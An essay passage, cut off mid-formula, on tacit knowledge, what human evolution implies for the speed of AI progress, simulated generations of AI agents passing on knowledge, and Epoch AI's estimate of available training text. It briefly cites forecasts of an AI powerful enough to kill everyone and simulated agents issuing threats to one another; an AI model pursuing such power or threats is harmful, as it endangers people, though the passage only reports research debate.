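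Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, seven minutes of seeing contains about as many bits as 20 years of speech. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, but the comparison still makes it unlikely that the quantity of information in words accounts for most of what children learn.

A few bits can still save a long search. In the earlier example, a problem takes twenty correct steps with a hundred options at each, and random guessing would solve it once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. Naming the right option at each step takes log<sub>2</sub>(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the whole solution takes about 133 bits. A speaker could convey it in under four seconds if the listener already knew all the options and their names. Learning what the names refer to takes much longer, and for people it depends heavily on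 seeing and doing.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks digital systems have a great advantage in sharing knowledge. A brain's knowledge is tied to its own nerve cells, so a pupil can acquire it only by learning to produce similar behaviour. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" for this reason. Identical copies of a digital network can share what they learn by averaging. If a thousand copies each read a different thousand documents, each copy works out how it would change its weights, and a program averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. Each copy then has weights shaped by a million documents, although it has read only a thousand.

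In the CEOInterviews clip *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a neural network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. A person speaking at 39 bits a second would have to talk nonstop for more than 800 years to say as much. But most of those bits carry little new information. In 2017, Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed the changes that copies exchange by factors of 270 to 600 without making the trained networks less accurate. Even after compression by a factor of 600, a trillion bits would take 16 months to speak.

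Averaging works only between copies that start with the same weights and combine their changes regularly. As Bengio points out for brains, the strength of one connection has meaning only in relation to the others, so averaging two networks that trained separately from different random starts usually produces a network that performs badly. Such networks have to share what they have learned through their outputs, as people do. Averaging lets copies share what they have learned more quickly, but it can't supply how to do something if none of the million documents explains it.

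### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn that keeps the bicycle upright has a radius of

*r* = *v*<sup>2</sup> / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *v* is the speed, *φ* the angle of lean and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it doesn't help a beginner to ride.

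The sociologist Harry Collins found the same kind of gap in physics. In 1970 a Canadian laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and several British laboratories tried to build one. Collins interviewed the scientists and reported in 1974 that nobody had succeeded using published articles alone. Every group that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Talking to an intermediary who knew the subject but hadn't built a working laser was not enough.

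Part of the reason was rivalry, since scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more. Other details were missing because nobody knew they were important. For example, the wire between a capacitor and the upper electrode had to be short, and some people built successful lasers by copying a layout with a short wire, without knowing that its length mattered.

Collins later described a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing, and for about 20 years no Western group could match their result. A Glasgow group matched it in 1999, after the two teams had worked in each other's laboratories. The Moscow method included tricks such as using grease from the experimenter's own skin on the thread that held the crystal.

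Neither case proves that words could never have been enough. Journal articles are short, and nobody tried to build the laser from a manual of several hundred pages. Collins later distinguished between knowledge that people haven't written down, knowledge that depends on having a human body, and knowledge that a person can acquire only by living among those who share it. Someone could have written down the length of the wire once its importance was clear. A beginner has to practise riding a bicycle whatever the instructions are, but an engineer can put Polanyi's formula into a robot's steering program.

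People also leave some tacit knowledge in their writing without trying to. Native speakers of English say "a lovely little old house" and would hesitate over "an old little lovely house", though few could state the rule. A language model can learn the rule because it has shaped millions of sentences. With enough written examples, a model may also learn how a good editor cuts a paragraph or how a mathematician chooses the next step. Text is a much poorer source for manual skills such as working flint or glass, because an article usually describes the finished object and leaves out most of the movements, failed attempts and adjustments that produced it.

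## What human evolution suggests about the speed of AI progress

Language, culture and larger brains all developed in the six or seven million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Writers on AI disagree about which made the most difference, and the answer affects how suddenly machines might improve. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet human technology includes nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees use tools such as plant stems to fish for termites. If a modest change to the brain produced that difference, a modest change to an AI system might have a similar effect.

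### The argument from chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for a sudden jump in AI ability in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. In his view, natural selection didn't have time to add many genes, and early humans didn't evolve to do chemistry or metallurgy, so the few changes that occurred must have helped with many kinds of problems at once. He concluded that small changes to some mind designs would greatly increase their general ability, and that AI developers could come across such a design.

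Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, had rejected this inference in a 2018 essay. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output would have to grow about 19% a year for four years, compared with about 3% recently. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to kill everyone appeared.

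Yudkowsky's inference depends on what caused the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and on whether AI developers have already built that cause into their systems. It also depends on whether the gap would have appeared suddenly if evolution had favoured technology all along.

### What evolution was selecting for

Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at DeepMind, quotes Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for making tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. A simple change could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things without spreading. Evolution does not select for skills that only distant descendants will need. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, although their group gains a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, judge their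 systems by usefulness at every step, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

Yudkowsky compared this argument to saying that evolution built a jet engine by accident because it wasn't selecting for speed, whereas an industry that profits from speed would build propeller planes first. He accepted part of the comparison and called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a paper aeroplane. But he doubted that AI systems equivalent to propeller planes would have time to double the world economy before somebody built the equivalent of the jet.

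Ngo considered why no other species has advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and put a rough probability on each of three explanations being the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are of little use without strong general and social skills | 40% | Sudden gains are possible even if developers always select for usefulness |
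| They would be useful, but selection on individuals hardly rewards them | 45% | Gains should be gradual, because developers do reward them |
| They are too complex to evolve without strong general and social skills | 15% | Some abilities may arrive suddenly once others are in place |

In the 40% explanation, the benefits of copying grow faster as copying becomes more accurate. Suppose each person teaches a skill to one other, who learns it with probability *p*. The chain lasts about 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, which is 10 if *p* is 0.9, 20 if it is 0.95 and 100 if it is 0.99. Steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable within a fairly short time.

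Christiano's argument depends on the 45% explanation. A first speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo finds it hard to believe that these obstacles were decisive, since chimpanzees do help one another, and language could have begun within families in the same way. He also imagined people breeding monkeys to make progress towards a technological civilisation, and leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as uneven as ours was.

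Nobody has tried this with monkeys, but a breeding experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959 provides some evidence. The breeders selected foxes only for tameness. When Brian Hare and colleagues tested kits from this line in 2005, they were as good as puppies at using human gestures to find hidden food, and better than kits from an unselected line. Social skills can evidently improve within decades when selection favours a closely related trait. This supports Christiano's argument, though following a pointing finger is a much simpler skill than accumulating knowledge.

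Christiano's argument also assumes that AI developers won't overlook simple improvements for long. Ngo saw only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in a 1969 book. Computers get faster while an idea is neglected, so it may produce a bigger jump when somebody tries it. But the argument doesn't require developers to be cleverer than evolution, because even poor engineers would notice most gains in usefulness as they arrived, provided the gains came in small steps.

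### Better reasoners or better pupils

In published conversations with Yudkowsky (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), Ngo said he had found the argument from chimpanzees fairly compelling until he looked at the details. He had come to think that a sharp cultural shift caused part of humans' rise, and that AI training would not repeat that shift.

For the same debate, Ngo wrote a fuller account of how humans differ from chimpanzees. Humans have bigger brains and grow up in a much richer culture. They also have small adaptations of motivation and attention, such as infants' interest in speech and mimicry, that make them better at learning from others. Ngo thinks a major change in how brains reason is unlikely, because the two species' brains are so similar and evolution had so little time. On this account, chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but don't direct their intelligence at learning what others know.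 Ngo predicts that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for learning and cooperating, raised in an equally rich culture, could work as manual labourers and perhaps operate machinery.

Yudkowsky replied that people reuse the same reasoning for very different problems. In an earlier conversation with Ngo, he pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He thought people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. His account leaves room for culture, because he attributes the speed of the later rise to new ways of thinking that required no new biology. But somebody had to invent those ways of thinking, and everyone else had to be able to follow them.

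The best-known direct comparison supports Ngo's view. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. Both groups got 68% right on tasks about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children got 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. If humans had evolved much better general reasoning, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. However, the children had spent more than two years in human company, and abilities such as planning develop later in childhood.

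Growing up among humans doesn't give a chimpanzee human abilities either. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised Washoe almost like a child and taught her about 130 signs from American Sign Language, whereas a child knows thousands of words by the start of school. By contrast, deaf children in Nicaragua created a language of their own. They had no common language when new schools brought them together from the late 1970s, but within a few years they began to create a sign language, which younger pupils made more complex. No group of apes is known to have done this. So human biology contributes something important, but that could as easily be a strong desire to communicate as a better ability to reason.

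Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that human brains had reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago, although their shape kept changing until sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and modern science a few centuries ago. Most of the growth in human power therefore happened while our brains stayed essentially the same, which suggests that culture produced it.

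Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, asked Yudkowsky why evolution had not gone further if a small change to a general reasoner brings such large gains. Yudkowsky suggested that selection pressure may have run out before humans reached the point where further gains were easy, and that people who invent things capture little of the benefit. Ten thousand generations is also a short time for evolution. The long delay weakens the claim that general reasoning leads quickly to great power, but it doesn't show that culture alone explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

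The human genome cannot hold what parents know, so each child has to learn it again. Ngo and Yudkowsky did agree that this pressure had made people better at unfamiliar tasks. The genome's size may not be the limit, though, since most of it seems to have no function. If Ngo and Yudkowsky are right, AI systems that receive most of their knowledge during training are under less pressure of this kind, so they could know a great deal and still be worse than people at learning something new.

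### Learning that survives death

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed a reason why culture might have had such a sudden effect. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on part of what they had learned, learning, which was very fast but had always restarted almost from nothing in each generation, could build on its earlier results.

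Pope estimated the difference in speed by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to

2 × 31.6 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

compared with one round of natural selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, about 126,000 updates survive for each round of selection. Pope concluded that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

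That figure assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a round of selection, which nobody knows how to check. Counting information instead gives a much smaller ratio. In an idealised model by the physicist David MacKay, the information that selection can add per generation in a sexually reproducing species is on the order of the square root of the genome's size. For a genome of 6.2 billion bits, that is about 79,000 bits. A person hears roughly 4.1 billion bits of speech in 20 years, and one part in 10,000 of that is 410,000 bits, only about five times as much. Real evolution probably falls far below MacKay's limit, and a society pools what many people learn, so the true ratio should be higher. Culture is very probably faster, but Pope's calculation doesn't establish by how much.

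The argument about AI doesn't depend on the exact number. Pope points out that no company trains millions of models for billions of steps each, deletes them all, and keeps only a small adjustment to the starting point. Companies spend most of their training compute on a single large run. OpenAI tuned its training methods for GPT-4 on models that took 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. AI developers therefore aren't discarding a comparable amount of learning that they could suddenly start to keep. Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out useful training data for themselves, but he expects smaller jumps than the human one.

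Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, objected that animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach, young animals imitate, mothers pass on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams. About 10% of the nerve cells in certain areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Kulveit considers these cells a high-capacity channel for imitation. If passing on learned information is so useful and so many ways to do it have evolved, that ability alone cannot explain why only humans advanced so quickly.

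Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the appearance of ideas that spread faster than people lost them. In the model by Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, a rare skill spreads if *pn* exceeds 1, where *p* is the chance of learning the skill from one teacher and *n* is the number of teachers. With three teachers and *p* = 0.3, *pn* is 0.9 and the skill dies out. With *p* = 0.4, it is 1.2 and the skill spreads. Small improvements in copying can therefore have almost no visible effect for a long time, then a very large one once *pn* passes 1.

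Kulveit also imagines an ancestor who would gain a large advantage by repeating one particular 128-bit message. The message is about three seconds of speech, so the ancestor could have more than enough capacity to copy it and still gain nothing until somebody found it by chance. Kulveit thinks nobody understands the human case well enough to use it as evidence against a jump in AI progress, but he doesn't conclude that a jump will happen.

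Pope replied that the other channels for passing advantages between generations have reached their capacity. A young beaver inherits a dam, which gives each generation about the same head start as the last, whereas human culture can pass on more with each generation. This explains why beavers haven't come to dominate the world, but not why only humans acquired a channel that keeps growing. Some animal traditions improve for a time and then stop, so the answer probably lies in what removes the limit on improvement rather than in social learning itself.

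A model published by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in 2018 offers one explanation of why this was so rare. Simulated individuals learn alone or from others and move between groups. Knowledge helps them survive, while larger brains make survival harder. Bigger brains hold more knowledge, which can support larger groups, whose members have more to copy from one another. This growth reinforces itself only under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate copying and ancestors who were already good at learning alone.

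One writer on AI forecasting used this work to argue that cumulative culture makes a sudden advance in AI more plausible. In the model, a takeoff can happen even though selection rewards useful knowledge the whole time, which contradicts Christiano's explanation. The writer expected that AI would also improve at learning alone until it reached a threshold, and then gain very quickly by learning from others.

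Language models developed in roughly the opposite order, absorbing a large share of written culture before companies made heavy use of trial and error. This weakens the forecast, though it doesn't refute the model of human evolution.

### What is left for AI to gain

Both Ngo and Pope think that AI has already benefited from human culture. Ngo adds that people smooth out AI's effects by doing whatever an AI system cannot yet do. He thinks the human rise was abrupt partly because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from, whereas AI learns from humans.

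Yudkowsky answered that the loss of one threshold doesn't rule out others. He said people imagine that the story of AI will be simple because they don't know it yet. For instance, nobody can enlarge a brain or merge two, while a company can run a program on more machines. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 discussions, pointed out that copying knowledge accurately isn't the only ability whose benefits rise steeply. If a task takes 100 steps and a system gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it completes 37% of attempts without a mistake. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 90%. Skills such as engineering and management could therefore improve abruptly even if accuracy on single steps improves slowly.

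Evidence since 2021 partly supports each side. The evaluation group METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years, the kind of steady progress Christiano predicted. He also expected growth in world output to speed up eventually, but it has not, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that large economic effects would come late. Achievements in mathematics don't favor either side, because Ngo expected machines to surpass people at proving theorems long before they were general, and Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before any AI was powerful enough to end the world.

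In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argued that these trends may be a poor guide to the systems that matter most. Humans created languages, sciences and industries without an existing body of knowledge to learn from, while language models get most of their knowledge from human work. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI that learns on its own, as human societies did, and thinks its rise could be very abrupt. On this view, AI could still make a jump like the one humans made, even after training on human culture, because that jump came from the ability to create culture.

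Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, draws a related distinction in *What General Intelligence Requires*, arguing that language models have access "to the products of transmission, not to the process". A model may have read centuries of court judgments, but it has never decided a dispute or written an opinion that later judges had to follow or distinguish. Bakshi thinks that a general intelligence must be able to inherit, reinterpret and add to knowledge, and that no system in use in early 2026 did so in the relevant sense.

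Bakshi concedes that this is harder to establish than the need for the products of culture. The evidence comes mainly from humans, and a single example can't show what every general intelligence would require. Courts are also a demanding test, because the authority to decide cases comes from a legal system, not from ability. By a looser standard, AI systems already take part in culture when people and later models build on software those systems wrote.

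Bakshi uses the distinction to argue that larger models alone won't produce general AI, and doesn't discuss how fast progress might be. But if taking part in transmission matters, Ngo's claim that AI has already had the cultural gain is only partly right. Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that a new idea explained to GPT-4 in one conversation would be missing from the next, whereas a person would usually remember it. A later model can learn from such conversations if its developer trains on them, and notes or search can help in the meantime. If developers found an efficient way for every copy of a model to keep and share what any copy learned, AI would gain something much closer to what culture gave our ancestors, and it would start with far more knowledge than they had.

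## Simulated generations of artificial learners

Researchers can't rerun human history without teaching, but they can build artificial learners, periodically replace them with new ones, and remove one part of the process at a time. These learners, called agents, are programs that observe an environment, choose actions and receive a score for the results. Early experiments used neural networks that started with no knowledge, while recent ones often use language models, which start with a great deal.

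### Languages that newcomers can learn

In a communication game, two networks exchange symbols that mean nothing at first. In the usual design, described by Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, one network sees something and sends a message from a fixed set of symbols, the other acts on the message, and both adjust their weights to increase the reward.

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, used a question-and-answer game. The answering network saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, such as a solid purple square. The asking network had to report two of these attributes after two rounds, with each network sending one symbol per round. They scored only if both attributes were right, which a random guess achieves one time in 16. To test whether symbols had come to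 stand for separate attributes, the researchers withheld every object with certain pairs of attributes, such as green dotted ones, from training and then tested the networks on those objects.

In one experiment, researchers paired five neural networks that asked questions at random with five that answered them, and replaced one of each with an untrained network every 25,000 rounds. The newcomers weren't taught the language, but they scored sooner if they used symbols their partners already understood. Over eight generations, this raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 13% to 46% in the best configuration, and populations that trained just as long without replacement did worse. Replacing the oldest networks, the worst ones or random ones gave similar results. A recent arrival made the same mistakes as an older network, so it had almost certainly learned the language from others.

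Unlike Kirby and colleagues' participants, these networks didn't already speak a language. But they did best when the researchers cut the vocabulary to a minimum and erased the answerer's memory of its own last symbol. Rita and colleagues note that a small vocabulary itself pushes agents towards structure.

### Following a demonstrator, then doing without one

Those newcomers needed thousands of rounds to pick up a language, but a person can learn a route from one demonstration. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by a team at DeepMind, describes agents that can also learn a route this way. An agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order it doesn't know. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere. The agent can follow the cycle in either direction, so a random order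 of *n* spheres is right with probability 2/(*n* − 1)!, which is one in 3 for four spheres and one in 60 for six.

The team trained the agents by reinforcement learning, without any recordings of people, and identified five ingredients:

- a memory that lasts through the episode
- an expert in the same landscape, which was a scripted bot that knew the order
- dropout, meaning that the expert vanishes and reappears at random
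- an extra training target, predicting where the other player is, which makes the agent pay attention to it
- a program that makes the landscapes harder when the agent is copying well and easier when it isn't

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the published version, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) report how agents did without each one. Agents without memory, without an expert or without the attention target scored nothing. Those with no expert learned to avoid the spheres, since a wrong one lost them a point. Agents whose expert never vanished learned to follow it but couldn't carry on alone. Without the gradual increase in difficulty, agents did much worse in complex landscapes.

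The researchers measured transmission as

½ (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E* + ½ (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E*

where *E* is the expert's score and each *A* is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. An agent that only follows gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route gets about 1. In a simple landscape, the measure rose to 0.75 during training, then to nearly 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent could work out the order by experiment, and it ran the course more efficiently than the bot, which always went through the centre of each sphere when touching it was enough. Agents that had never had an expert didn't learn to experiment. In this case copying was a stage on the way to independent discovery.

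In 1,000 trials with a demonstrator bot, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. It copied just as faithfully when the bot demonstrated a wrong order, and kept to that order after the bot had gone, although it was losing points. It had met only near-perfect experts, so training gave it no incentive to learn the checking that makes Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda's critical learners successful. The experiments also stopped after one act of transmission, so no agent learned from an agent that had itself learned from another.

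### Several generations against one long life

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, added the generations. In one version, each generation is a complete training run:

1. Several agents start with random weights, each in its own copy of the environment. The best agent of the previous generation is there too, but no longer learns.
2. At step *t* of *T*, the newcomer can see its predecessor with probability 1 − *t*/(*T* − 1). It always can at the start, about half the time midway, and never at the end.
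3. The newcomer gets reward only for its own success at the task, and nothing for resembling its predecessor.
4. After the last step, a program picks the agent with the best final score, and the next generation watches that one.

The first generation can watch only an untrained network, so in effect it learns alone. The test is whether generation *G*, after *T* training steps of its own, outperforms a single agent trained for *G* × *T* steps. Derex and colleagues used the same control with people.

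In a second version, a generation lasts only one episode of several trials, and knowledge accumulates in the agents' memory while their weights stay fixed. The agents first train alongside an oracle that can see the answer but makes deliberate errors. In the test, the best agent of the previous generation replaces the oracle and repeats its own final trial for the new agents.

| Task | New weights each generation | New memory each generation |
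|---|---|---|
| Guess the next digit of a hidden sequence | After one round of accumulation, better than a single agent trained for five generations' worth of steps | Better than a single agent with equal experience, and better than the oracle |
| Find the right sequence of goals on a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the nearest squares | Better than a single agent trained for four generations' worth of steps | Better than a single agent, with a slight drop once agents act alone |
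| Find a short route through cities whose positions are partly hidden | Better than five generations' worth after two generations, but little improvement after that | Better than an agent with one generation's experience; agents given the full amount failed to learn |

Generations beat a single learner here, which is surprising because solo players with four sessions beat chains of people in the totem-pole game. Cook and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, a network's tendency to commit to its earliest experience and stop improving. Resetting the last two layers of a single agent's network also helped, and combining generations with resetting worked best. Part of the gain from a new generation therefore comes from starting with a fresh network, whatever the new agent sees. The comparison also counts the steps of only one agent per generation, although the program chose the best of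 several.

Training with an oracle that was too accurate made later accumulation worse on the digit task, because agents came to depend on copying and explored too little. Agents trained with one that was too random learned to ignore others. The best agents had trained with an oracle that was useful but unreliable, which is roughly the situation Rogers' copiers had no way to handle.

### Language models that inherit only text

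With language models, every generation can have identical weights and inherit only text. The simplest experiments are versions of the children's game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated texts between English and languages such as French and Thai. Longer chains distorted the content more, and adding languages or models often did too. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI had retold 100 times in succession. The study concludes that the chain filters information in ways that readers may not notice and may even prefer.

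According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), text that models repeatedly paraphrase or translate can keep diverging or fall into a cycle. Cycles are typical when a model always picks the most probable next token. Each text then has exactly one successor, so a chain that returns to an earlier text repeats forever.

A prompt can hide this drift. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that models in an earlier telephone experiment were told to relay messages "as accurately as possible", which may have made the content look more stable than it otherwise would. The researchers reran the experiment with a plain request to relay the message, and again with a request to be inaccurate.

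Retelling can hardly improve a text, because the model gets no feedback on which version is better. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) instead gives models tasks they can succeed or fail at, using 56 small text games with hidden rules and invented names. An agent plays one life, then writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which plays the same game from a different starting position. The design follows Tessler and colleagues' chains of video-game players, and the control is one agent that plays all eight lives and remembers everything.

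All six models learned less in the chain. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives, or after two and a half to three for two of the weaker models. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history didn't get through the notes. The rules do fit, since every model did well with a 300-character note by the game's designer. Liu used further variants to find where the loss came from. These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives, out of 5, in the ten games where it lost most:

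| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| New agent each life, given the full record instead of a note | 4.29 |
| One agent playing all eight lives | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did no harm. Limiting the record to 300 characters did some, but most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. A rule that takes several lives to work out exists at first only as scattered observations, and a writer who doesn't yet see that they matter leaves them out. Asking for evidence, revisions or a structured list barely helped.

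Across all the games, the notes of GPT-6.1 Sol stated 30% of the rules correctly after the first life and 50% by the fifth, where they levelled off. A rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. Treating the few wrong rules as missing, the share *x* that is right should follow

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 0.89*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + 0.14(1 − *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

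Starting from 30%, this gives 48% after the fifth life and levels off at 56%, close to the actual results. The notes stop improving when each agent forgets as much as it adds. The agents' scores were still rising in the eighth life, though, so the chains were still improving, only slowly.

Tessler's human players did keep up with solo learners. They played the same levels as their predecessors, so a message could describe a route. Such a message would have been useless in Liu's games, which nobody has yet tested on people.

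### Populations that check or build on one another's work

The system in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) puts knowledge back into the models' weights. Four small language models from different developers each solve program-generated problems. A solution is kept only if all the other models judge it correct, and the models then rank the remaining solutions on qualities such as clarity. The best go into a shared collection, and every model trains on it once it holds 1,024 solutions. Training on model output can harm a model, but here each model's average score on four mathematics and science tests rose, by between 8.8 and 18.9 points.

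The four models averaged 41.5% before interacting and 54.8% afterwards. Without the peer check they reached only 37.8%, which is worse than where they started. The check is so effective because it requires unanimity. If each of three models wrongly accepts a bad solution 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three accept it 2.7% of the time. If they share a misconception, that rate can be as high as 30%, which is a good reason to mix models from different developers. The method suits mathematics, where checking is often easier than solving, and would be much weaker for a question like whether a manioc recipe is safe.

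*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, does not use test scores. Its language-model agents live on a grid, eat, reproduce, and die when their energy or allotted time runs out. They can also leave texts that outlast them, which other agents can read, edit or destroy. A separate language model later analyzes the logs to work out which texts were based on earlier ones.

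In one line of descent, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. In another run, an order that everyone report to a "command hub" provoked a series of manifestos for independence, followed by a threat to destroy unauthorised collaborations. Some texts were clearly useful, such as one agent's path markers, which later helped others navigate and find food. But a longer plan isn't necessarily better, and models trained on many protocols and manifestos can write new ones without help from their ancestors.

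### Interaction as a source of new data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that progress in AI will depend less on absorbing data and more on generating it. An agent that acts creates its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into a routine and has nothing more to learn. Other agents can prevent this, because each one's progress changes the situation that the rest face. A beginner at a board game would lose every game against a grandmaster and never find out what works, but against a copy of itself it wins some games, and its opponent improves along with it.

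They concede that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of worthwhile strategies shrinks as the players improve, so new situations stop appearing. They also concede that copiers can crowd out inventors, as in Rogers' model, and that no system they knew of had achieved what they call compounding innovation, in which each advance opens the way to others. They propose combining several kinds of interaction and building in some of the parts by hand.

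How much was built in varies a lot between these experiments:

| Experiment | Supplied by the designers | Produced by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Invented language, 2019 | Vocabulary, reward, timetable of replacements | Meanings of the symbols and their structure |
| Following a demonstrator, 2022 | Expert with the answer, attention target, rising difficulty | Recall of the route, and later experimentation |
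| Generations of agents, 2024 | Timetable for watching, choice of the best agent, and an oracle in one version | Improvements that no predecessor had shown |
| Checking one another, 2025 | Problem generator, unanimity rule, models trained on human text | Solutions and judgements |
| Texts that outlast their writers, 2026 | Death, reproduction, lasting text, models trained on human text | Contents of the texts and the groups around them |
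| Chains of notes, 2026 | Hidden rules, compulsory notes, models trained on human text | Knowledge of the rules |

Researchers can set the environment and the reward without invalidating a result. The people who learned to remove cyanide from manioc didn't choose their environment either. But they had no set schedule for when to watch others and when to practise alone, and no outside judge to pick the best person to learn from. Cook and colleagues' agents had both, which weakens the experiment as a model of how culture begins. It is still good evidence for the narrower claim about data, because by acting in their environment, later generations discovered things about it that no earlier agent had demonstrated.

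Open-endedness is a harder standard. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for systems that keep producing new things with no limit fixed in advance (*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*). A hidden sequence, a cycle of spheres and a game with five to eight rules all have a best possible score, so agents that learn them can't meet this standard. *TerraLingua*'s world has no such limit, but it also has no measure of improvement.

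With language models, it is also hard to separate what a population has worked out from what its members had already read. Liu's games deal with this best. They use random made-up words as names, and the weakest model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without a note and in 95.8% with a note from the designer. So what the chains learned about the rules came almost entirely from their own play, though one agent with a good memory learned it faster.

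## How much text there is and how fast models use it

Every commercial chatbot begins with knowledge from human writing, as did the language models in the chains of notes. The stock of text that developers could train a model on is finite, and training sets grew so quickly in the early 2020s that researchers began to forecast when developers would run out.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The full calculation is in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), a paper they revised in 2024, and it has three steps:

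1. Count the raw text. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these figures gives 440 trillion tokens. Epoch's median is 510 trillion, because it allows for uncertainty in each figure.
2. Adjust for quality. Models learn better when developers remove spam, menus and duplicates, which leaves 10% to 40% of the text.
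3. Adjust for repeated reading. Letting a model read the remaining text several times is worth as much as having two to five times more of it.

Multiplying 510 trillion by the geometric means of the last two ranges, 20% and 3.2, gives about 330 trillion. Using the low ends of both ranges gives 102 trillion, and using the high ends gives 1,020 trillion, close to the limits of Epoch's interval.

Epoch then projected demand in two ways. One was to extend the past trend, in which training sets grew about 2.4 times a year. The other started from computing power. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and DeepMind researchers had found in 2022 that a fixed number of operations gives the best model when *D* is about 20*N*. Replacing *N* with *D*/20 gives

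*D* = √(20*C*/6)

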